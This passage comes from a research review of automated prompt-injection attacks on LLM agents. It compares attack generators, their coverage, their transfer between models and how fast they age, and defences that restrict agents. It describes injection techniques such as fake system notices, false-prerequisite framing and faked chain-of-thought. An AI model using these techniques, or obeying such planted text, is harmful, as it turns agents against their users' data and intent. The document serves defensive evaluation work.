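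Across all scenarios, the sweep and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7 for 98 texts with an encoder instructed to represent rhetorical strategy. With a second encoder and no such instructions, PIMiner scored 13.9 and the sweep scored at most 11.8. After Damianakis and Psounis removed the scenarios that the stock message breaks, the sweep scored higher than PIMiner with both encoders. With the first encoder, the sweep scored 14.9 for 132 texts, compared with 10.1 for PIMiner.

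Removing those scenarios is reasonable for judging the sweep, because AUTOPI never reached the sweep on them. But the first comparison is the relevant one for describing all the attacks a developer would receive from AUTOPI, and there PIMiner's attacks were at least as varied by this measure. The evidence is stronger in the comparisons with the trained attacker and AutoDojo, especially AutoDojo, which ranked last among the adaptive attackers with both encoders.

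Neither check shows that the contents of PIAtlas caused the variety. Asking an LLM for 132 different attacks, while showing it the ones it has already written, might work nearly as well. SIRAJ gained most of its variety that way. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test this or try AUTOPI with another taxonomy.

### Haiku 5.5 and IPI Arena

The results are much less clear on a robust target. Damianakis and Psounis chose 97 AgentDojo scenarios, one for each user task, and ran the attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how many scenarios the attackers broke, and the classes and techniques among the successes.

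| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock message, one attempt | 4 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
| AUTOPI, sweep and refinement | 6 of 97 | 5 | 9 |
| AUTOPI, refining the stock message | 6 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 2 | 4 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 5 of 97 | 4 | 7 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 1 | 1 |

The AUTOPI paper describes this as 20% to 50% more successes and 25% to 400% more class coverage than the other adaptive attackers. The sweep broke one more scenario than PIMiner or the trained attacker. The stock message accounted for four of its six successes, so the two extra classes came from only two messages. The budgets were also unequal, with AUTOPI allowed 529 attempts per scenario, the trained attacker 100 and AutoDojo 30. These figures are good evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists all of these attackers, but they provide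 almost no evidence about which one finds more kinds of weakness.

On IPI Arena, again with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the sweep broke 14 of the 41 scenarios, PIMiner 16 and the trained attacker 15. On the 21 scenarios that PIMiner hadn't trained on, the sweep broke 10, PIMiner 9 and the trained attacker 8. All of these differences could be due to chance, but the sweep's result is still respectable because nobody had trained or adapted it for the benchmark.

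On IPI Arena, the coverage ranking reversed. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner's attacks contained 16.9 distinct techniques, the trained attacker's 13.5 and the sweep's 8.8. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the small sample, which favors an attacker that packs more techniques into each message. PIMiner's messages had 5.2 technique labels on average and the sweep's had 1.6. This explanation is plausible because the ranking on AgentDojo is the same in samples of eight, but the sweep leads once samples reach 60. IPI Arena is too small to show whether the sweep would also take the lead there in larger samples.

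On this benchmark, AUTOPI's attacker model also declined some of the harmful goals, so about a quarter of the attempts in the sweep produced no usable line. Such refusals limit how useful a catalogue of techniques can be.

### Are varied attacks better training data?

Developers train their models on the attacks that testers find, so they may care more about what a model learns from those attacks than about a coverage score. If a model trained on 500 fake notices learns to resist only fake notices, a smaller but more varied set of attacks would be better.

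*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of training a model on attacks that cluster around a few templates. The team trained Qwen3-4B on stock attacks and on attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against it. The generated attacks concentrated on two templates. After training, the success rate of an InjecAgent attack family that the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

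Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as evidence that a narrow attacker can leave a model worse off, but it is weaker than it sounds. The 25.7% seems to be the rate before any adversarial training, since the other "before" figures match those of the undefended model. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the clustered attacks from that of the stock ones. The stock-attack rates also come from only 420 cases, so a five-point rise could be chance. The same training reduced the average success rate of all the unseen stock attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, although it failed on one family.

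*TRACER* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Training the model on three families of attack reduced their success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%. The training also protected against unfamiliar attacks, though less well. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 10.0% on reworded versions and from 70.0% to 23.8% on attacks designed to target what the model had learned.

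#### Rewarding new strategies

He, Wang and colleagues then built ReTA, a training method that rewards the attacker for new strategies as well as for success. An LLM writes a short record of the strategy behind each successful injection. A program uses these records to learn a dictionary of basic strategies, each with a name and an explanation, so that it can describe any attack as a mixture of a few of them. When the attacker writes a new injection, a judge scores how fully the dictionary explains it. Injections that the dictionary explains poorly earn a higher reward, and the successful ones enter the archive from which the program relearns the dictionary every 50 training steps. The dictionary therefore serves much the same purpose as PIAtlas, but a program writes and keeps extending it.

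To test the reward, the researchers trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and measured how often ChatInject, a held-out attack family, succeeded against it. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. This drop is encouraging, but the varied attacks from the fifth phase produced a defender no better than the ordinary attacks from the first phase did. All four figures are multiples of five, which suggests a small test set.

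Against the complete ReTA defence, six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time on both models tested, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75%. However, ReTA also trains the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request, and much of the defence's robustness may come from this reasoning. In an earlier experiment, adding such reasoning reduced the success rate of unseen stock attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%, with no change in the variety of attacks.

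Rewarding variety can also backfire. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly lowered an attacker's success in its training domain and raised it outside that domain, but training collapsed under some other settings. Not every trained attacker needs the reward to keep its attacks varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses a threshold set in advance, so that a diversity ratio above 0.75 doesn't count as a loss. In one check, the ratio was 1.08 after the attacker's first-attempt success had risen from 4% to 42%. In a check on another run, it was 0.77, just above the threshold.

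#### Are new attacks made of old parts?

The best evidence that broad coverage helps in training comes from work on jailbreaking. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. They learned a dictionary of these skills, much as ReTA later did for injections, and found that they could use it to explain and reconstruct unseen attacks. Models trained on varied combinations of the skills became more robust to unseen jailbreaks.

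Damianakis and Psounis also report that robustness to unseen attacks improved when the training set covered more skills but stayed the same size. The RL-Hammer experiment lacks this kind of comparison, which changes variety without changing quantity. However, their result concerns requests for forbidden content, which a model can resist by refusing, whereas an agent under injection has to ignore the attacker and still finish the user's task. Nobody has yet trained one defender on AUTOPI's attacks and another on an equal number of PIMiner's to see which resists new injections better.

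If injections are also built from reusable parts, a catalogue of those parts could prepare a model for attacks that nobody has written yet. But a tester would have to try combinations, and AUTOPI's sweep specifies only one sub-technique at a time. Its 132 entries make 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, far too many to run on every scenario, so someone would have to choose the promising ones.

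## Where does codified knowledge fail when the target changes?

A fake system notice might work on one office assistant and fail on another. The notice may be brittle because it exploited a quirk of the first assistant. Or the second assistant may resist every attack, which would lower the success rate in the same way.

In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, PIMiner's strategy library did far worse on Claude Haiku 5.5 than on Qwen3.6-35B, the model it came from. AUTOPI's sweep, which learns nothing in advance, also did far worse on Haiku, so most of PIMiner's drop is probably due to Haiku's robustness. To measure how brittle codified knowledge is, testers need to know how often it works on the new target and how often an attack made for that target works.

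### Finished attack texts

AgentDojo's stock message, written in the user's name, asks the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before continuing with its task. On Qwen3.6-35B, it worked in 10.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios but in none of the 41 in IPI Arena. If it had the same chance of working in both, 41 failures would happen only about 1% of the time. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the message's wording suits AgentDojo's scenarios specifically. IPI Arena's stricter standard for success may also have contributed to the difference.

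Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the IPI Arena competition, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them in the same scenarios on all 13 competition models and two others. The share of attacks that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken.

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
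|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a weakness many models share to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model. That is plausible, but scenario difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and if those were the easiest, almost any attack on them would transfer well. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make the attacks look more portable than they are. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove the first problem.

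Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally broken. On each of the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these attacks worked again, so a transfer rate of 44% may not be far below what the same attacks would achieve on Opus 4.5 itself. The 2.5% success rate on Opus 4.5 includes these reruns. It amounts to about 67 successes, of which at least 22 came from the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5. Therefore, at most about 1.7% of the attacks that had broken other models worked on it.

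Some attack texts transferred far better than average. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Broader strategies varied with the kind of agent. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies each for tool use, coding and computer use, and only attaching a harmful command to a harmless one appeared on more than one list. Imitating the model's own reasoning was among the top three for the GPT models, the Claude models and the open models. It did slightly worse than some other strategies in the reruns, perhaps because models write their reasoning in different formats.

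### Trained attackers

A test of brittleness needs an attacker's success rate on the model it was trained against and on other models, and Wen and colleagues measured both. They used RL-Hammer to train separate attackers against several models, each time adding Llama-3.1-8B as an easy target, then tried every attacker on the other models. They also trained the GPT-5 attacker against GPT-5-mini. The table shows how many of 100 InjecAgent cases each attacker succeeded on.

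| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **98** | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | **72** | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63 | 0 | **92** | 10 | 10 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 2 | 0 | 8 | **83** | 36 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 24 | 8 | **77** |

The attackers' average success rate was 84% on the models they had trained against and 19% on the other four. Every model in the table had at least one attacker that broke it in 72 or more cases, so the low rates are mostly due to brittle attackers rather than invulnerable models. Even an attacker trained against GPT-5-mini never broke GPT-5.

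As with the human attacks, attackers trained on a robust target transferred better to a weaker one than the reverse. The attacker trained on GPT-5 did well on GPT-4o, but the one trained on GPT-4o hardly ever broke GPT-5. The GPT-5-trained attacker broke Claude-3.5-Sonnet in only 6 cases, though, compared with 83 for the attacker trained on that model. Models evidently have their own weaknesses, which an attacker won't necessarily learn by practising on a stronger model from another company.

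Part of the reason may be that these attackers learn so little. Wen and colleagues found that the attackers often settled on one opening sentence and one closing sentence, which they put around any goal. A tester could then discard the trained model and add the two sentences by hand, but they would be as brittle as any other finished attack text.

Chen and colleagues report better transfer for *Learning to Inject*, whose learned endings for attack messages carried over to unseen tasks and model families.

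#### New tasks for the same model

The main tests of PISmith kept the target the same and changed the task. The attacker's success rate averaged 87%, but it was only 61% on questions about long documents where the user had asked for only the answer. Yin, Geng and colleagues then added 100 examples from that set and 100 from another to the attacker's training data, which raised the average to 99%.

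The attacker may have transferred better because it was instructed to present its goal as a newly required official step in the user's task. This false-prerequisite strategy also dominates PIMiner's library. It wasn't enough by itself, since plain GRPO had the same instructions and rarely succeeded.

Training data mattered even more for agents. An attacker trained only on AgentDojo's office workspace broke GPT-5-nano in 38% of scenarios across the full benchmark, with ten attempts each. Adding the GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to its training raised this to 75%. PISmith looked worse than PIMiner because of the 38% figure, which apparently resulted from narrow training data and not from a limit of reinforcement learning.

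#### Does GPT-Red generalise?

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red generalises to unfamiliar environments, target models and testing set-ups. They also found that attacks tailored to one defender often failed on others. These findings are compatible because GPT-Red can query a new target and revise its attack, so its skill at probing may transfer even if its attack texts don't. RL-Hammer's attackers had no such chance to learn about the new model.

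The comparison with human attackers supports the claim for new environments because the competition's goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. It is weaker evidence for new models because GPT-Red had probably trained against the target model.

### Action models

Action models describe the system around a language model, so they should depend less on how a particular model reacts to text. They can still omit a condition that matters on a new system. Two studies of conventional intrusions examined how often this happens and how well language models can write these conditions.

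*Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) presents a planning model of 16 ATT&CK techniques. On an isolated Windows 11 machine, Varunsegar ran tests from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that each carry out one technique. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o translated the descriptions and results into conditions and effects, Varunsegar corrected their output, and a standard planner searched for plans.

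The study examined how many categories such a model needs for the facts it tracks. AURORA, an earlier system, uses nine, such as files, processes and users, while Varunsegar used five. The planner found plans for 13 of the 16 techniques with both versions. The results had to match because Varunsegar made the nine-category version by relabelling the same facts, and such labels don't affect planning. The extra categories added a distinction in only one technique, where they separated the presence of an archiving program from the creation of a file.

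Individual facts mattered much more. One technique uses an administrator's account to run commands on another machine, so the account obviously needs administrator rights there. In Varunsegar's test, it had those rights and the command still failed, because Windows by default withholds them from some accounts that log in over a network. After Varunsegar changed that setting, the same command worked. A model that doesn't include this setting as a condition is too coarse, and produces a plan that passes every formal check but fails on any machine with the default setting.

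Unnecessary conditions cause the opposite problem. Varunsegar wanted a four-step chain in a particular order, so the model required an attacker to run a script before making a program start automatically at login. In the tests, the automatic start worked without the script, so a planner using this model would miss attacks that begin with the automatic start.

The 13 plans also look better than the test results behind them. One of the 13 techniques, stealing credentials from memory, failed in all 11 tests, and the planner could include it only because Varunsegar had given it a placeholder condition. Another technique, injecting code into a running program, has no action in the model. Antivirus software blocked 11 of its 13 tests, but the technique might work on a machine with different protection, so the model partly reflects the defences of the one computer used for testing.

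#### Errors in translation

Varunsegar had to correct 89 (11%) of the 808 facts that the language models proposed. If errors were independent, a plan that relied on 20 uncorrected facts would contain at least one error about 90% of the time. Some errors came from the test library, whose labels for whether a test needs administrator rights were unreliable for at least two techniques. The language models also made more mistakes when a test succeeded at one step and failed at a later one.

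*CVE2AP* tested whether language models could write the entire planning model from short public descriptions of software flaws. It used 12 versions of the prompt and 21 flaws for which experts had written reference models. The table shows results for the best of the six language models and for the largest one that ran locally.

| Check | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 86.9% | 39.7% |
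| Planner finds a plan | 78.6% | about a third |
| Correct meaning, according to an LLM judge | 93.1% | over 20% |
| Correct meaning, according to text similarity | 53.8% | over 20% |

Typical errors included using a variable that the action hadn't declared and putting a negated fact where PDDL doesn't allow one. A planner detects these within milliseconds. When CVE2AP returned the planner's error messages to the language model and allowed up to three retries, the share of outputs with valid syntax rose by as much as 49 percentage points, and the share with a plan rose by as much as 41.

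The planner can't detect a missing condition or a misunderstood flaw, though. The two measures of meaning disagree widely, and the LLM judge seems lenient. If all the percentages cover the same outputs, the judge approved some planning models for which the planner found no plan. The retries could also do harm, because a language model told that there is no plan might delete a condition that does prevent the attack. The result would pass the planner's check but fail in practice, like the Windows plan.

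An action model of an LLM agent can be too coarse in the same way. For example, it might include "the assistant can send mail" for an office assistant that can write only to addresses its user has mentioned. The entry is true, but a plan that relies on it to mail private data to an outsider will fail.

### Defences that restrict the agent

A catalogue of wordings helps an attacker persuade an agent, but some defences limit what the agent can do regardless of what it has read. Progent checks tool calls against detailed permission rules. DRIFT generates such rules while the agent works and keeps injected content out of the agent's memory. ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) is a third such system.

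Damianakis and Psounis tested all three defences with attacks that AUTOPI had already found. For each AgentDojo scenario where AUTOPI had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, they reran one successful text, unchanged, once with each defence around the same model. The results cover the 351 scenarios that all three defences support.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded again | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
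| Progent | 7.7% | 27 |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 9 |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 29 |

These rates are a lower bound on what AUTOPI could achieve. It wrote the attacks for an undefended agent and could not revise them, and each scenario got only one text and one run. An adaptive attacker might find an action that the rules allow.

The defences may also have stopped fewer attacks than the figures suggest. They reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, and an agent that can't finish its task may never reach the planted text. Some attacks might have failed on a second run even without a defence, as many did in the competition reruns.

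Still, defences that leave the agent's permissions alone do much worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers broke four such defences, including MELON and Meta-SecAlign, at least 95% of the time. They add that CaMeL, which fixes the permitted flow of data from the user's request, resists injected text by construction, so rewriting that text can't test it.

Testing such a system takes different knowledge. The tester has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, or a mistake in the rules. An action model or attack graph is much better suited to this than a list of persuasive tactics. Yin, Geng and colleagues note that writing accurate policies for varied applications remains difficult, so mistakes in the rules are fairly likely.

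### Is generic search any less brittle?

Generic search can adapt to a new target, but it still depends on its starting text. On AgentDojo, AUTOPI's success rate was 24 percentage points higher when it refined the stock message than when it swept through the catalogue. On IPI Arena, where the stock message fails, refinement broke 12 of 41 scenarios and the sweep broke 14. That difference could easily be chance, but refinement had lost its lead. Much of its success on AgentDojo evidently came from a message that people had written for AgentDojo.

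The results of a search also depend on how success is defined. Wen and colleagues gave RL-Hammer a small extra reward for putting its output in the right format, and the attacker learned to produce the format but rarely broke the target. In PISmith's non-agent tests, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an attack had worked and was instructed to accept a response that followed the main intent even if some details were wrong. By that standard, an attack that made an office assistant mail data to a mistyped address would succeed, but it would fail AgentDojo's checks. An attacker trained with a lenient judge may not learn to get such details right.

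Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B as both attacker and judge in every AUTOPI run, so it isn't clear how well either mode would work with another model in those roles.

Restrictive defences can remove the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. If a rule blocks every harmful call, every attempt fails and no message earns a reward, however persuasive it is. A tester that can read the rules could see that more rewording won't help and look for another tool.

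A method that writes its knowledge down can start again on a new target, just as search can. Damianakis and Psounis say that building PIMiner's library takes about 2 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 78 for training the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues developed. If a library stops working on a new target, replacing it may take less compute than retraining an attacker.

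## How fast does codified attack knowledge go out of date?

Staleness is the fall in attack knowledge's success against newer targets when nobody has edited the attack text, strategy file or catalogue entry. For example, if the office assistant keeps the same tools but its developer replaces the language model every few months, a fake system notice that worked in January may fail by December.

### Measuring a half-life

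If success falls by the same proportion every month, a half-life describes the decline. Suppose a tester runs the same attacks twice, *t* months apart, with success rates of *s₀* and then *s₁*. The half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(s₀ / s₁)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Months since the first test | Old attacks, unchanged | New attacks, written for the current model | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
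| 0 | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 20% | 28% | 0.71 |
| 12 | 10% | 20% | 0.50 |

The old attacks' success rate has a half-life of six months. New attacks produced by the same method on the same budget also became half as successful over the year, so part of the decline is due to the target becoming harder to attack by any means. Relative to new attacks, the old ones have a half-life of 12 months. Testers can use the six-month figure to estimate how long an old attack set stays useful and the 12-month figure to estimate how much they would gain by rewriting it.

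Real declines are less smooth, because success rates change abruptly when a developer releases a model. Both tests also have to allow the same number of attempts. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. A tester who allowed 100 attempts in the first test and one in the second would see a steep decline even if the model hadn't changed. If none of the old attacks work in the second test, the formula would divide by zero, and the test gives only an upper limit on the half-life.

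Damianakis and Psounis also note that companies can change or retire hosted models, so they recorded versions and dates and released every injection that AUTOPI generated, which lets others score the same texts again later. Google DeepMind may be better placed to measure a half-life because, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Those runs test new attacks, so the company would also need to replay old ones unchanged.

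### Old attacks on newer models

AgentDojo's stock message dates from 2024. It succeeded in 47.7% of scenarios against GPT-4o, 30.7% against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, 10.4% against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The message's age can't explain the gap in success rates between the first two models, which both date from 2024, or between the last two, which were both current in 2026.

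If the pairs are two years apart, the half-life is between 7 and 15 months, depending on which models are compared. The true uncertainty is wider, because the set-ups differed. The message succeeded in 98 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, but only about two of them were in the office workspace, the environment that has grown most since 2024. With the original mix of environments, the rate would have been about 15% instead of 10.4%, assuming the added workspace scenarios are as hard as the old ones. The Haiku figure is based on only four successes in 97 scenarios, though a low rate is consistent with *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

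Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which compared successive versions of its own models. Wallace and colleagues reran human-written attacks from the late-2025 competition on GPT-5.6, whose training had excluded them, and none worked after one grading error was discounted. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. The two sets of attacks may not be identical, but the success rate fell from at least half to zero within about a year.

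GPT-Red's own attacks show a smaller difference. Wallace and colleagues collected some from its training run and replayed them on other GPT versions. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so later models had become harder to break with the same texts. But this test used new attacks on old targets, so it doesn't show how well the attacks will work in future.

### Search methods age too

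A method that writes new attacks in every run can also lose its effect. He et al. ran VeriGrey, the fuzzer that uses tool calls as feedback, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as both attacker and target. It averaged 67.8% on AgentDojo and 67.5% on AgentDyn. Against Gemini-3.7-Flash, it never exceeded 0.7%, even when the newer model was also the attacker.

The older figures use VeriGrey's metric, which counts goals reached at least once, while the newer ones count executed tests. A campaign normally has 100 runs to reach an average of 8.7 goals. If 0.7% of runs succeed, that is 0.7 successes per campaign, enough to reach at most about 8% of the goals. By VeriGrey's metric, the fall is therefore still very large, from 68% to perhaps 8%.

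Outdated wording can't fully explain this, because VeriGrey writes new texts each time. It still starts from the same kind of seeds, follows the same rewriting instructions, and depends on the benchmark's fixed user tasks. Any of these could be out of date, or Gemini-3.7-Flash could be much harder to attack on those tasks.

#### GPT-Red against successive models

Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red attack each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt fell with every version, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. They tested the models without the safeguards that surround them in deployment, so a real attacker would do worse.

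GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, so these figures resemble the column of new attacks in the invented example. They suggest much of the fall in old attacks' success rates comes from models becoming more robust. But GPT-Red's weights were fixed, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on its attacks, so the model may partly have learned GPT-Red's usual patterns of attack. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained still succeeded on nearly half of their test cases against a version of GPT-5.6. A low success rate for one attacker, even an adaptive one, doesn't mean a newly trained attacker would fail.

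In OpenAI's smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of an attacker and a defender at several points in self-play and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better against nearly every copy of the defender, including the early ones. In this experiment, at least, the attacker learned new attacks without losing its ability to break old targets.

### Why attacks stop working

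One reason attacks go out of date is that training on some attacks can make a model resist others it has never seen. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on datasets and a whole field, agentic coding, that it had held out of training. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best case.

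Another cause is training on published attacks, which may protect a model against familiar wording and little else. To detect this, a tester has to try new attacks as well as old ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The old attacks were therefore a poor guide to what a new one could do, though the study doesn't show that the defences had been trained on them.

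Changes to the agent's software can have a similar effect. He et al. tested ASPIRE on two agent designs with the same model and tools. One plans and acts in a single loop, and the other separates planning from execution. In AgentDojo's office workspace, 35.4% of tests succeeded against the single-loop agent and 52.6% against the other. In banking, the single-loop agent had the higher rate, at 75.3% compared with 64.6%. ASPIRE wrote new tests for each design, so some of the difference may come from the search. Even so, if a developer updates the model and the software together, a change in attack success can't safely be attributed to the model.

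Old attacks can also become effective again. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic found that teaching Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. An attack that no longer works through a calendar entry could therefore work again when the user copies the entry into the conversation.

#### New channels

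Old knowledge can also become incomplete while every attack in it still works. Attackers now plant text in tool descriptions, in an agent's long-term memory and in messages between agents. If the office assistant gains a long-term memory, a tester that covers only mail and calendars will miss attacks that persist in that memory. The tester's success rate may not change, so a half-life wouldn't reveal the problem.

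Damianakis and Psounis describe these as new channels for familiar ways of constructing an injection. If they are right, PIAtlas needs no new class when developers give agents memory, because a fake system notice is constructed the same way whether it arrives through memory or another channel. An attack graph, however, needs new nodes and links as soon as memory is added.

### Does more general knowledge last longer?

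General knowledge probably outlasts specific knowledge. Attack texts would go out of date first, then strategies, then classes of technique, and a graph of the agent's tools would last until the agent changed. The coverage of AUTOPI's sweep on two models appears to fit part of this idea.

| Level of PIAtlas | Found on Qwen3.6-35B | Found on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
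| Techniques | 31 of 34 (91%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |
| Sub-techniques | 78 of 132 (59%) | 10 of 132 (8%) |

But both models are from the same year, and the sweep broke only six scenarios on Haiku, compared with about 400 on Qwen. Damianakis and Psounis also used a stricter labelling rule for Haiku, counting a technique only if the labelling model identified it in all three runs.

A more basic problem with using coverage to test the idea is that a class counts as covered if any one of its sub-techniques works, so classes will always appear to last longer than individual sub-techniques. Suppose a class has 20 sub-techniques, and each independently has a 10% chance of still working on next year's model. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The class would probably still count as covered, even though 90% of its sub-techniques, on average, had stopped working. A better test is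 whether an attacker who knows only the class can still find a working text with reasonable effort.

#### A technique that aged quickly

The best evidence against a simple ordering is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which planted text imitates the model's private reasoning. Wallace and colleagues generated new attacks of this type and used them as direct injections, placed in the conversation. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Because the attacks were new, the result shows that the technique itself, not just particular texts, had lost nearly all its effectiveness against OpenAI's models. This happened after OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which relied heavily on the technique.

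Other attacks that fake the source of a text, as imitating a model's reasoning does, may still work. One of them, turn injection, worked well against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it isn't known whether it would still work on GPT-5.6, which is made by a different company. How quickly a technique goes out of date evidently depends a great deal on whether developers train against it, and they are most likely to train against techniques that work well.

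#### Strategies and graphs

There is less evidence on how quickly strategies go out of date. VeriGrey's instructions recommend context bridging, which makes the attacker's goal look like a step in the user's task, but VeriGrey failed against Gemini-3.7-Flash. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained learned much the same strategy and used it successfully against GPT-5.6-Terra. The strategy may still work while VeriGrey's way of carrying it out is out of date, or the two targets may just have different weaknesses. Testing PIMiner's frozen library on successive versions of one model, alongside a library rebuilt for each version, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

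For graphs, the argument is based mostly on how testers build them. ASPIRE derives its first links from the tool specifications, and those links stay valid when a developer changes only the model. But its record of which links are supported or blocked describes how one model behaved and may not hold after a model upgrade, so it needs to be tested again.

For ASPIRE, He and colleagues designed a memory that holds search advice instead of attack texts, because concrete attacks often transfer poorly between agents. They didn't test whether the advice stays useful over several generations of models.

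### What developers say about fixed attack sets

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic warns that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist established patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Damianakis and Psounis quote this passage. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI raise the same concern about training, writing that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small datasets.

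Companies still use fixed sets of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google both replay a set from the public competition behind IPI Arena. Replaying a fixed set is a reasonable way to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness, and it makes models easy to compare. But a low attack success rate on a fixed set is misleading as a measure of how well a model would withstand a new attacker.

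Some organisations replace their tests instead. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark quarterly through new competitions so that models don't saturate it (*Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*). For its Workspace products, Google collects and catalogues new attack methods through internal and external programmes. Google DeepMind (2025) gave the rapid change in models as one reason to automate the search for weaknesses, which is slow by hand.

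### Keeping the knowledge current

For years MITRE revised ATT&CK about twice a year. ATLAS has monthly releases, which probably reflects how unsettled AI security still is. OWASP published editions of its Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Damianakis and Psounis don't mention a fixed schedule for PIAtlas, but they describe it as a living taxonomy that they will update as new exploits appear.

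New releases mostly add knowledge that the catalogue lacked, so frequent revision doesn't mean that old entries have stopped working. It can still make coverage figures hard to compare over time, because coverage is a share of the catalogue. AUTOPI's 31 techniques are 91% of the 34 currently in PIAtlas. If the next version had 40, the same attacks would cover 78%, with no change in the attacker or the target. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with the catalogue version.

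Adding an entry to AUTOPI requires no new code, but someone has to rerun the sweep to find out whether the entry works. One sweep of AgentDojo without refinement took about 91,000 agent runs and 29 GPU-hours on Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner's library takes little compute to rebuild, but Damianakis and Psounis needed more than 220 GPU-hours to use it on the full benchmark with up to 100 attempts per scenario. Most of the compute for updating a learned library can therefore go to testing the new target, which a developer would have to do anyway.

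ASPIRE rebuilds and tests its graph in the same run. If He and colleagues report costs per distinct vulnerability, finding all 96 across seven environments cost between $50 and $190 in total. At that price, a developer could afford a new graph with every model release.

OpenAI's approach is much more expensive, because it has trained successively stronger attackers since GPT-5.2 and used them in training each new model.

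## Does written expertise still help when the attacking model is strong?

OpenAI's habit of training a new attacker for each model fits a view that many AI researchers hold, that in the long run computation beats expertise. The best-known statement of it is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning eventually overtook them. The argument has four premises:

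1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. Building in human knowledge helps at first.
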